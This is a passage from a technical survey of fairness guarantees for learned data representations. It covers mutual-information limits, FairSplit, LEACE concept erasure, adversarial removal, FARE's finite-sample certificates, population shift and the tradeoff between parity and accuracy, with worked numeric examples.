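In the three-cell example with groups of equal size, I is about 0.066 nats. The formula gives a limit of 0.36, compared with the exact bound of 0.30. If group 0 is a tenth of the applicants, I falls to 0.024, but the limit is 0.37 and the exact bound is still 0.30. Applying the equal-groups formula to 0.024 would wrongly give a limit of 0.22, and the rule "select cell 3" has a larger gap than that. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the owner must bring I below 0.005 nats if the groups are equal and below 0.0018 if one group is a tenth of the population.

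Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this kind of penalty to train an encoder that receives only X, with a decoder that receives both Z and S. The penalty applies to all information in Z, so training favors a Z that doesn't repeat what the decoder already gets from S. On Adult, the estimated information about sex was between 0.01 and 0.08, compared with 0.28 to 0.63 for two earlier methods whose encoders received S as an input. If these figures are in nats, 0.63 is all the uncertainty about sex in Adult, and values of 0.01 and 0.08 limit the gap to at most 0.15 and 0.43, respectively. These limits depend on the accuracy of the estimates, which came from another trained network.

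Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, use the name "bounded statistical parity" for the condition I ≤ ε. They look for the representation that reveals most about a task under this condition and under a second limit on how much it reveals about X. (An ε of 0.1 doesn't mean a parity gap of 0.1.)

They allow some leakage because forbidding all of it can leave nothing useful. Suppose X is a single yes-or-no feature that 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 have. An encoder that sees only X outputs some signal with probability u for people with the feature and v for people without it. The expected share of people who get the signal is 0.55u + 0.45v in group 1 and 0.5u + 0.5v in group 0. These shares are equal only if u = v, in which case the signal reveals nothing about the feature either. Zamani and colleagues prove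 a general version of this for features with as many possible values as S. The three-cell example avoids the problem because it has more cells than groups. Merging cells 1 and 3 removes all information about S but still distinguishes cell 2 from the other two.

One of their constructions uses the whole leakage allowance through randomised response, starting from a representation that is independent of S and adding S itself for a randomly chosen fraction of people. With equal groups and an allowance of 0.066 nats, that fraction is about a tenth, so the largest parity gap is also about 0.1. But if an employer selects only people whose representation shows "group 1", the selection-rate ratio is 0. A limit on mutual information therefore doesn't keep the ratio from falling to 0, and neither does a small predictability bound.

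### A limit for every value of the representation

A stricter condition applies to each value of Z separately. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, require that learning any single value z must not change the probabilities of the groups much. They measure the change by the χ² distance. Write η(z) for the probability that a person with value z belongs to group 1. For two groups, the condition is

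(η(z) − q1)² / (q0·q1) ≤ ε for every z

Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on the gap. The difference p1(z) − p0(z) equals m(z)·(η(z) − q1)/(q0·q1), so

TV = ½ Σ m(z)·|η(z) − q1| / (q0·q1)

By the condition, |η(z) − q1| is at most √(ε·q0·q1), and the values m(z) add up to 1. Therefore

gap ≤ ½·√(ε / (q0·q1))

(Their formal definition writes the limit as ε², in which case the gap is at most ε/(2·√(q0·q1)).)

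For the three cells with equal groups, cells 1 and 3 each have a χ² distance of 0.184, and cell 2 has a distance of 0. The formula gives a bound of 0.43, which is looser than the 0.36 from mutual information because it treats every cell as if it were as revealing as the most revealing one.

In return, the pointwise condition also limits the selection-rate ratio. It caps η, and the formula in *Provably Fair Representations* converts the largest η into the lowest possible ratio. If the groups are equal in size and η is at most 0.556 everywhere, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.012, the ratio π0/π1 is at least 0.8 and the parity gap is at most 0.11. No positive limit on mutual information guarantees a minimum ratio above zero, as the randomised response example shows.

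Zamani and colleagues show that for small ε a nearly optimal encoder follows from a single matrix calculation, with no adversary. But they assume that the owner knows the true distributions, and their basic version requires X and S to have the same number of values. For an owner who has only a finite sample, Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, point out that limiting what a trained model reveals about S does not show that a gap measured on the training sample holds in the population.

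### FairSplit and kernel dependence

Kernel methods measure dependence by comparing pairs of people. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is large if people with similar representations also tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable definition of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel, HSIC is 0 exactly when Z and S are independent.

*FairSplit* uses HSIC to divide a network's internal representation into two parts. The classifier works only from the Fair Space, and the Sensitive Space gives information about S somewhere else to go. Training lowers HSIC with S in the Fair Space and raises it in the Sensitive Space. A mask of zeros and ones assigns each coordinate to one of the two. For each coordinate, the algorithm calculates its variation among people with the same label, V_label, and among people in the same group, V_group. The mask value is

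V_group / (V_label + V_group)

rounded to 0 or 1 after some smoothing. A coordinate with V_label = 2 and V_group = 6 gets 0.75 and joins the Fair Space, because it tracks the label more closely than the group. On a set of celebrity photographs, CelebA, penalising HSIC in the whole representation lowered the parity gap from 0.53 to 0.27. The mask brought it down to 0.22, and the training terms for the Sensitive Space to 0.18.

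The method comes with a theorem. Let d be the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, K the number of classes and B the largest weight in the classifier's final layer. Then

difference in mean logits ≤ C·B·√(K·d)·√HSIC

Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The constant C depends on group sizes and equals 1/(√2·q0·q1) for two groups. For trained models, the right-hand side was about twice the actual difference on Adult and 14 times the actual difference on COMPAS, where the smallest group was 5% of the data.

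The theorem limits the difference in average logits, not selection rates, and covers only classifiers that are linear in the Fair Space. Its HSIC also uses linear kernels, which detect only differences in the groups' means, although training uses a Gaussian kernel. It is therefore not a guarantee for all downstream classifiers. For example, the two repaired features with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 each have mean 0 in both groups, so the linear HSIC is 0 and the theorem limits the difference in mean logits to 0. Yet the linear rule "select everyone with a total above 1" has a gap of 0.24, and the best nonlinear rule has a gap of 0.59.

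The experiments in *FairSplit* point the same way. Fresh models, called probes, tried to recover sex from the Fair Space. The last row of the table applies 2·BA − 1 to the nonlinear probe:

| | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap with ordinary training | 0.194 | 0.528 |
| Parity gap with FairSplit | 0.010 | 0.183 |
| Balanced accuracy of a linear probe | 0.605 | 0.882 |
| Balanced accuracy of a nonlinear probe | 0.785 | 0.945 |
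| Parity gap the Fair Space allows, at least | 0.57 | 0.89 |

FairSplit's own classifier has almost no parity gap on Adult, but a hostile buyer of the Fair Space could build a classifier with a gap of at least 0.57. The nonlinear probe for sex scored 0.791 on the representation from ordinary training, so the Fair Space hides sex from a nonlinear model hardly any better than that representation does.

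FairSplit does better when the buyer of the representation is indifferent to parity. In one test, it learned a Fair Space from photographs while predicting high cheekbones. A new linear classifier then used that space to predict whether the person was young, without any information about sex. With features from the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary training. On the CelebA task in the table, with a nonlinear classifier instead of a linear one, the gap was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training with the same kind of classifier. On Adult, average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases first, fell from 0.767 to 0.729.

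A representation can have a small kernel distance between groups and still reveal the attribute, even with a Gaussian kernel. In the LAFTR health experiment, Madras and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which for two groups is closely related to HSIC. It was 0.011 for the representation with no fairness training and 0.000034 for a version of the representation trained against a prediction-level adversary. The second value is more than 300 times smaller, but a newly trained predictor recovered age from both representations with an accuracy of 0.787. Shrinking every coordinate can produce this result, because a Gaussian kernel of fixed width then gives every pair of people a high similarity while the representation keeps all its information.

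### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure starts from a finished representation, such as the output of a large pretrained model, and removes one attribute from it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a formula and needs no adversarial training. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), it rescales the representation so that all directions vary equally, removes the one direction that correlates with S, and undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the two groups' means equal, this one changes the representation least.

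When the representation has the same mean for every value of S, no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. This property is called linear guardedness. A logistic regression trained to predict S from the representation therefore makes the same prediction for every input.

Equalising the group means is enough for the three cells. If three yes-or-no coordinates record the cell, LEACE moves cells 1 and 3 to the same point, which lowers the predictability bound to 0. With four cells that hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of group 0 and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of group 1, the bound is 0.4. LEACE again equalises the means but leaves the cells at four different points. A buyer can look up which cell each point belongs to, so the bound remains 0.4.

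Linear guardedness also doesn't prevent every linear decision rule from having a parity gap. LEACE would leave the two features with correlations of ±0.8 unchanged, because their means already match across groups, yet the linear rule that selects people whose features sum to more than 1 has a gap of 0.24. The guarantee covers predictors trained to guess S, but an employer trains on a different label and then picks a cut-off, which can produce a gap when the groups have equal means but different spreads.

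It also holds only for the sample on which the owner fitted LEACE. He and colleagues warn against checking it by training a linear predictor of S on that same sample. The predictor will do no better than chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new people.

The main criticism of LEACE is that it ignores the task. Suppose 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have a positive label, and the average positive and negative representations differ by D. If the groups' means are equal *within* each label, their overall means still differ by 0.3·D. Both can be equal only if D is 0, in which case linear predictors can no longer use the representation to predict the label. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, equalises the overall means while keeping the representation's covariance with the label. TC-LEACE, by He and colleagues, instead equalises the means within each label. On chest X-rays,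 where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, TC-LEACE recovered most of the predictive value that LEACE had destroyed. However, TC-LEACE is the linear counterpart of equalized odds and leaves the difference of 0.3·D in place by design, so it is unsuitable for an owner who wants parity.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, find that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear predictors. Their method, Obliviator, erases the attribute gradually, so an owner can see how much less useful each step makes the representation. Representations from more capable models lost less usefulness because they separated attributes more cleanly to begin with. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that adversarial training often erases an attribute incompletely. It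 proves a guarantee against nonlinear predictors for an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute but still lets a decoder reconstruct the original when given the attribute.

Training on a finite sample makes the representation only approximately independent of the sensitive attribute. Luo and colleagues therefore combine adversarial training with a statistical test that bounds the parity gap of every downstream classifier at a confidence level the owner chooses.

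## Measuring the bound and trusting a certificate

To certify a representation, an owner needs an upper limit on the predictability bound, 2·BA(h*) − 1. A trained attribute predictor gives only a lower limit, so using its score in place of BA(h*) makes the data look safer than they are, and a worse predictor increases this error.

Adversarial training adds to the problem because it trains the encoder against one particular predictor. If that predictor can't predict the sensitive attribute at the end of training, this is weak evidence that other predictors can't either.

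### What a fresh predictor recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. Their encoder turned each message into a vector. A classifier used the vector to predict either the message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary used it to try to guess the author's race, gender or age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, the attacker, with the adversary's architecture on the same messages. Both groups were equally common in the data, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

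For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, which looks like complete success. The attacker reached 56.0%. The last column below applies 2·BA − 1 to the attacker's accuracy after adversarial training:

| Encoder's task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Parity gap the vectors allow, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
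| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but the adversary's own accuracy, around 50% throughout, gave no hint of how much was left. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the standard error on 10,000 test messages is half a percentage point. (The race labels came from a model that used the author's words and location, so these texts reveal "race" unusually well.)

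Sensitive attributes remained predictable even in the messages the encoder trained on, since attackers tested on held-out parts of that data still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 messages that were new to the encoder, the attacker for race and sentiment scored 59.7%, higher than before.

Strengthening the adversary did not reliably help. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy for race and sentiment from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Tripling the adversary's weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, the attacker scored 60.6% against an encoder trained with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% when the adversary had more hidden units.

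An attacker can beat an adversary of identical design because it trains against a fixed encoder, while the encoder keeps changing as the adversary learns. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) add in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that most methods update the adversary by only one or a few small steps at a time, so it never gets close to the best predictor of its own type.

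A different type of predictor can recover more of the sensitive attribute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information that a given family of predictors can extract from data, and shows that adversarial methods minimise this information for the adversary's family. Its experiments used three families on the Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health data: a vote among nearby training examples, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. Each family usually extracted the least information from representations trained against that family. One encoder trained against the voting method mixed the groups evenly, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

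Gupta and colleagues used two adversarial methods to hide sex in the Adult data. A new classifier with the adversary's architecture could not predict sex from the resulting representations at all. After standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the same classifier predicted sex easily. Adding a similar rescaling step to the adversary during training made little difference. Classifiers trained on some of these representations had larger parity gaps than an ordinary classifier trained on the original data.

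Standard scaling is reversible, so it doesn't change BA(h*), but it makes a good predictor easier to find. Processing can never raise the predictability bound, but it can raise the score of a particular kind of predictor, and many buyers routinely scale their data.

The buyer's choice of model matters for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how much accuracy it kept across a range of parity gaps, where higher is better. On Adult, LAFTR scored 0.26 when the buyer used a support vector machine and 0.09 when the buyer used a random forest. Their own method, which penalises an upper estimate of the mutual information, scored 0.33 and 0.30 with the same two models.

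### Leakage from current embeddings

Buyers increasingly start from embeddings, the internal vectors of a large pretrained model. Recent studies of medical images usually report how well these reveal the patient's group as an AUC. For two groups, an AUC of A guarantees that some cut-off on the predictor's score has a parity gap of at least

1 − √(2·(1 − A))

Plotting the share of group 1 above each cut-off against the share of group 0 gives a curve whose height above the diagonal is the parity gap at that cut-off. The area under the curve is the AUC. If the height never exceeds d, the area is at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2, and solving for d gives the formula.

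In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), chest X-ray embeddings predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. The AUC for sex means a buyer could select men and women at rates at least 63 percentage points apart. Differences in diagnostic performance between groups, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, ran in the opposite order, at 1.6 for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. These are not parity gaps, so the inequality doesn't apply to them, but they show that an attribute's predictability can be a poor guide to which disparities are largest.

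*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tested medical vision models and likewise found that the amount of demographic information in a model's embeddings did not predict how much a disease classifier relied on it. The reliance depended on how disease and demographics were related in the classifier's training data.

The choice of predictor can also change an auditor's conclusion. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared three ways of predicting race from the embeddings of X-ray models. A nearest-neighbour method performed close to chance for almost every model and a linear predictor failed for some, but a small neural network succeeded.

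The difference is largest after linear erasure, which removes only the information that linear predictors can use. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, linear predictors of age and sex fell to AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49 after erasure. A network with one hidden layer still predicted whether patients were 60 or over, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.80 across models. The largest parity gap that the erased embeddings allow is therefore at least 0.11 for the lowest of these AUCs and at least 0.37 for the highest. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) also reports that nonlinear predictors recovered some demographic information from chest X-ray embeddings after LEACE.

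The results are similar for photographs and tabular data. On frozen features from the image model CLIP, linear predictors of the sensitive attribute reached a balanced accuracy of only 50–64% when given the part of the representation that *FairSplit* passes to its classifier. On COMPAS, a tabular dataset, they did no better than chance. But a network with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting.

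*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined language models that summarise clinical records. It selected versions for which a logistic regression on the internal vectors guessed race with accuracy below a set limit. A simple predictor based on word frequencies still guessed race from the finished summaries better than chance, although the summaries seldom mentioned it. Likely clues include other illnesses, medications and social history. Summaries computed from the vectors alone could not contain more information about race than the vectors do, so either the summaries also drew on other information or the logistic regression missed some of what the vectors contained. An owner who releases both the vectors and the summaries has to measure how well the two together predict race.

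### Why a sample is not enough

More data alone doesn't solve the problem, because statistical methods can bound the error in one predictor's measured score but not how much better an untried predictor would do.

Suppose every person's vector is unique, as is typical of a neural network's output, and a coin toss has assigned each possible vector to one of the two groups. The vector then determines the group completely, so the predictability bound is 1. But because no vector occurs twice in a sample, no test on the sample can distinguish this population from one in which vector and group are unrelated. A certificate for continuous representations therefore needs an assumption about the population or the buyer's classifier.

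Gupta and colleagues approach the bound from above through mutual information. If the encoder sees only the original features X and adds random noise, then

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

Comparing the encoder's output with a fixed normal distribution gives an upper estimate of the first term. The second term needs a lower estimate, which comes from a network trained to match vectors to the right people within a group. Flaws in either comparison lead to overestimating the leakage, which is safer than underestimating it.

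However, the estimate may be very loose. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves that a matching estimate of this kind cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 4.9 nats for 128 people. Any information about individuals beyond that counts as possible leakage. With groups of equal size, an excess of only 0.1 nats raises the limit on the parity gap to 0.45. Gupta and colleagues also calculate the terms from samples without allowing for sampling error.

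### FARE's finite cells

FARE, by Jovanović and colleagues, avoids the coin-toss problem by limiting the number of different outputs. Its encoder assigns each person to one of k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. Each vector then occurs many times in a large sample, so the owner can count how often it occurs in each group. The 66 market segments in Dwork and colleagues' example already have this form.

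The encoder is a decision tree, which repeatedly splits people on one feature at a time. Its final branches are the cells. Each split minimises

(1 − γ)·G_label + γ·(0.5 − G_group)

where G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), and p is a share of the people in a branch. G is 0 if they are all alike and 0.5 for an even mix. With γ = 0 the tree only tries to separate positive from negative labels. With γ close to 1 it mainly prefers splits that leave the mix of groups about the same on both sides.

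Let w_i be the share of all people who are in cell i, and η_i the share of that cell's members who belong to group 1. As before, q0 and q1 are the groups' shares of the population. Bayes' rule turns the formula for the best balanced accuracy into

BA(h*) = Σ w_i · max( (1 − η_i)/(2·q0), η_i/(2·q1) )

Everything on the right is a proportion, for which standard confidence intervals exist. The owner divides the data into three parts and proceeds as follows:

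1. On the training data, which also built the tree, find lower confidence limits for q0 and q1.
2. On the validation data, count the members of each group in each cell and find upper confidence limits for 1 − η_i and η_i. Divide them by twice the corresponding limits from step 1. The larger result, t_i, is an upper limit on the cell's term in the formula.
3. On the test data, average t_i over all people. Then add a margin for sampling error, (t_max − t_min)·√(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where n is the number of people and ε the permitted chance of error in this step. The total, S*, is an upper limit on BA(h*).
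4. The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1.

Jovanović and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.005 in step 1, 0.04 in step 2 (divided among the cells) and 0.005 in step 3. These add up to 0.05, so with at least 95% confidence, no classifier that works from the cells has a parity gap above T*. The tree must be built without the validation data, because a tree fitted to that data could make the groups look more alike than they are.

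### A certificate for the three cells

Suppose the owner has 10,000 applicants in each part of the data, half from each group, and the shares in each cell exactly match those in the population. The true bound is 0.3.

In step 1, the lower limit for each group's share is 0.486 instead of 0.5. In step 2, cell 1 contains 2,500 people from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1. Group 0's share of the cell is 0.714, its upper limit is 0.733, and t_1 = 0.733/(2 × 0.486) = 0.754. Cell 3 gives the same value with the groups swapped. Cell 2 contains 1,500 people from each group. The upper limit there is 0.523, and t_2 = 0.538.

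Cells 1 and 3 together hold 70% of the applicants, so the average in step 3 is 0.7 × 0.754 + 0.3 × 0.538 = 0.689. The margin adds 0.004, which gives S* = 0.693 and T* = 0.39. Steps 1 and 2 each account for about 0.04 of the excess over the true bound, and step 3 for less than 0.01.

The certificate tightens as the sample grows:

| Applicants in each part | Certificate T* | True bound |
|---|---|---|
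| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If the owner merges cells 1 and 3, the true bound is 0, but the certificate from 10,000 applicants per part is still 0.06 because a finite sample can't prove that two distributions are identical.

Adding cells loosens the certificate, because each cell then contains fewer people and the permitted error must be split across more intervals. The number of cells therefore affects both how much a buyer can learn and how much the owner can prove.

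### Certificates on real data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on three data sets:

| Data set | Records | Sensitive attribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California | 183,941 | Sex | Income above $50,000 |
| ACSIncome, whole US | 1,587,856 | Sex | Income above $50,000 |
| Heritage Health | 218,415 | Age, split at 60 | Comorbidity index |

A neural network trained on one Health representation had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 0.26. The representation's certificate was 0.39. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, including random forests and logistic regressions. They trained half to predict the outcome and deliberately trained the other half to predict the age group. Some of the classifiers trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, but all 24 had gaps below the certificate.

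The effect of the number of cells appears in a series of runs with different priorities:

| Priority | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Observed gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the last two rows the observed gap falls while the certificate more than doubles. Part of the increase comes from sampling error, since these runs set aside only a tenth of the training data for validation and allowed cells with as few as ten people. The rest may be real, because finer cells can give a hostile buyer more information to exploit, even if one ordinary classifier doesn't use it.

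A transfer experiment supports this reading. Jovanović and colleagues reused Health representations to predict five medical conditions that the encoder had not trained on. For each condition, they chose the most accurate classifier with an observed gap of at most 0.05. The representations these classifiers used had certificates of 0.12 for three conditions but 0.43 and 0.57 for the other two, so a small gap on one task is poor evidence of a low ceiling.

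On the main tasks, FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of an ordinary classifier trained on the original features. FARE ran in 3 seconds on the California data, while the neural methods took 19 to 57 minutes.

The certification steps work for any encoder with finitely many outputs. The certificates for k-means clusters, which ignore group membership, were valid but much worse than the tree's. An owner who releases only prototype numbers could also certify the method of Zemel and colleagues.

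### Five requirements for a usable certificate

Jovanović and colleagues list five conditions that a certificate should meet and argue that no earlier method for learning representations meets them all:

| Requirement | Methods that fall short |
|---|---|
| Holds with a stated probability for the owner's actual sample | A method that adds random noise to the representation and gives a guarantee only on average over samples |
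| Accounts for the limited size of the sample | Madras and colleagues; *Provably Fair Representations*; Gupta and colleagues; *Fair Representation* |
| Needs no assumption about the population's distribution | A method that assumes a mixture of normal distributions; a method based on normalizing flows, which needs accurate density estimates |
| Covers every downstream classifier | Guarantees restricted to kernel models |
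| Gives a figure below 1 on real data | Madras and colleagues; *Provably Fair Representations* |

Nobody can calculate the bounds from Madras and colleagues or from *Provably Fair Representations* for a neural network's output. Restricting the buyer's classifiers makes the calculation possible. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, for example, shows that the information a limited family of predictors can use can be estimated from a sample with a known error. But the owner can't stop a buyer from using a model outside that family.

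Luo and colleagues (2025) later sought a high-confidence guarantee for neural encoders by testing a trained adversary on held-out data. The coin-toss argument also applies here. A test can account for sampling error in the adversary's score, but the guarantee covers every classifier only if the adversary is close to optimal.

### When the applicants change

FARE needs no assumption about what the population looks like, but the sample must come from the population in which the buyer will use the data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can do without this condition, because for every classifier that doesn't treat everyone alike, there is a population in which it violates parity as badly as possible.

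The proof constructs that population. A classifier that selects some people and rejects others always selects someone in one group and rejects someone in the other. For example, if it rejects nobody in group 1, it selects everyone in group 1 and must reject someone in group 0. In a population where one group contains only people like the one selected and the other only people like the one rejected, the parity gap is 1. Any representation with at least two different values allows a classifier of this kind, so no such representation can guarantee parity in every population.

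A less extreme change can undo the repair in the three-cell example. The owner has merged cells 1 and 3, so the merged cell holds 70% of each group and the bound is 0. Next year the employer also advertises at a college whose students mostly fall in cell 2, and most of those who respond belong to group 0:

| | Cells 1 and 3, merged | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, last year | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Group 1, last year | 0.7 | 0.3 |
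| Group 0, this year | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Group 1, this year | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An employer who selects the merged cell now takes 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. The bound is 0.3 again, as it was before the repair, although the encoder hasn't changed.

The damage is limited by how far the population moves. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if group 0's distribution over the cells moves by δ0 and group 1's by δ1, the new bound is at most

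old bound + δ0 + δ1

In the example this is 0 + 0.3 + 0. An owner with a certificate of 0.39 who expects each group to move by no more than 0.05 can still promise a gap of at most 0.49. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, and the results became somewhat worse.

A change in the relative size of the groups does not by itself invalidate a certificate, because parity compares shares within each group. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The certificate for the training population also covers the branch's applicants if those from each group resemble that group's members in the training set.

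Lechner and colleagues accept that a representation can guarantee parity when its designer knows the population and the population stays fixed, though they consider this rare in practice. *Fair Representation* presents its guarantees as what remains possible when the population doesn't shift. The clearest case is a closed file of records whose owner knows everyone's group. If buyers classify exactly these people, the owner can count the groups in each cell and calculate the bound with no sampling error. If a buyer considers only some of them, such as those who respond to an offer, the relevant population has changed.

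If a population changes, data owners can certify it again at regular intervals, but they need to know the group membership of a sample of the new people.

### Joined data

A buyer can also escape the bound by adding other information about the same people. In the example, an employer who receives the merged cells can ask applicants for proof of qualification. This separates cell 3 from cell 1 and restores the original bound of 0.3. The employer needn't have any wish to discriminate, since an employer would want to know applicants' qualifications anyway.

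As with separately repaired columns, two releases that each reveal nothing about group membership can reveal it completely when combined. Lechner and colleagues give an example for equalized odds that also works for parity. Suppose a retailer and a phone company each publish one yes-or-no feature about the same people. Each feature is "yes" for half of each group, so each has a predictability bound of 0, and both companies could hold valid certificates. But a person's two features always agree in group 1 and always differ in group 0. Anyone with both files can therefore work out everyone's group, and the bound for the joined data is 1.

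If the two data sets are independent of each other within each group, the bound for the joined data is at most the sum of the separate bounds. Otherwise the separate bounds can't be used to usefully limit the bound for the joined data, and the owner has to measure the joined data. That is impossible if the second data set belongs to someone else or doesn't exist yet.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that a single feature can't meaningfully be called fair or unfair without knowing which other features are used with it. An extra feature can widen the possible gap for a hostile buyer but never narrow it, while for a buyer who only wants accuracy, it may widen or narrow the gap. They prove that deleting the same feature can increase the most accurate classifier's equalized-odds gap in one set of features and reduce it in another.

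### Equalized odds for more than one task

With a fixed population, an owner can guarantee parity for all tasks at once. Lechner and colleagues show that this isn't possible for equalized odds. If two tasks have different true labels in the same population, and the groups' base rates differ for at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect predictions for the two tasks and ensure that every classifier using it satisfies equalized odds for both.

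This is because a buyer can use the perfect classifier for one task as the decision rule for the other. If that rule satisfies equalized odds on the second task, and the same holds with the tasks reversed, then each of the four possible label combinations must be equally common in both groups. The two groups would then have equal base rates on both tasks, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose the employer wants to hire the people in cell 3 and offer training to those in cell 1. Predicting both perfectly requires a representation that distinguishes all three cells. If the employer used the hiring rule, "select cell 3", for the training decision, it would select 40% of the people in group 0 who do not need training (0.2 out of 0.5) and 62.5% of those in group 1 (0.5 out of 0.8), which violates equalized odds.

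*Fair Representation* points out that even a representation with a predictability bound of 0 can be as unfair as possible by this criterion. Let Z be a yes-or-no feature that half of each group has. The people who have it are the qualified members of group 1 and the unqualified members of group 0. A rule that accepts everyone with the feature then accepts every qualified member of group 1 and no qualified member of group 0.

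*Fair Representation* also identifies tasks for which this cannot happen. If Z has the same distribution in both groups and determines the true label, every classifier based on Z satisfies equalized odds for that label. This is because the qualified people are those with certain values of Z, and those values are equally common in both groups. When the two conditions hold only approximately, the limit on the equalized-odds gap grows in proportion to how well Z predicts the group and how badly it predicts the label. An owner who doesn't know the buyers' tasks can therefore promise equalized odds only for labels that the representation predicts well.

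## What hiding the attribute costs in accuracy

An owner can always bring the predictability bound to 0 by giving everyone the same record, but such data are useless to a buyer. Base rates partly determine how much information about the label an encoder can keep while hiding the group. If positive labels are more common in one group, hiding the group also hides some information about the label the buyer wants to predict.

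### The least error that parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the error. Let b0 and b1 be the two groups' base rates, and e0 and e1 a classifier's error rates in each group. Within a group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of people wrongly selected minus the share wrongly rejected. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between the selection rate and the base rate:

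|π0 − b0| ≤ e0 and |π1 − b1| ≤ e1

The distance from b0 to b1 is at most the distance from b0 to π0, plus the distance from π0 to π1, plus the distance from π1 to b1. Therefore

e0 + e1 ≥ |b1 − b0| − |π1 − π0|

Under exact parity the last term is 0, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. At least one group then has an error rate of half that difference or more.

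No classifier's gap exceeds the total variation distance, TV, between the groups' representations, so for every classifier that uses the representation,

e0 + e1 ≥ |b1 − b0| − TV

The predictability bound therefore limits accuracy as well as the statistical parity gap. If the two groups have base rates of 0.2 and 0.5 and the owner has lowered the bound to 0.1, every buyer's error rates on the two groups add up to at least 0.2.

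The sum of the two groups' error rates weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. Suppose group 0 is a tenth of the applicants and a classifier satisfies parity with a summed error of 0.3. If all the mistakes fall on group 0, the classifier misclassifies 3% of all applicants but 30% of group 0.

### The cost in the three-cell example

With the original cells, an employer can select cell 3 and make no mistakes. The gap is 0.3, equal to the difference in base rates, so the lower limit on error is 0.

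Merging cells 1 and 3 removes all information about the group and raises the limit to 0.3. The lowest summed error any rule can achieve rises further, to 0.7. An employer who rejects everyone has this error, because they wrongly reject 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. So does an employer who selects the merged cell, because they wrongly select the people from cell 1, who are 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1.

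An encoder that is given each person's group can reach 0.3. It moves 30% of group 1, chosen at random from cell 3, into cell 1. Both groups are then split 50%, 30% and 20% across the cells, so the predictability bound is 0. An employer who selects cell 3 makes no mistakes about group 0 and wrongly rejects 30% of group 1.

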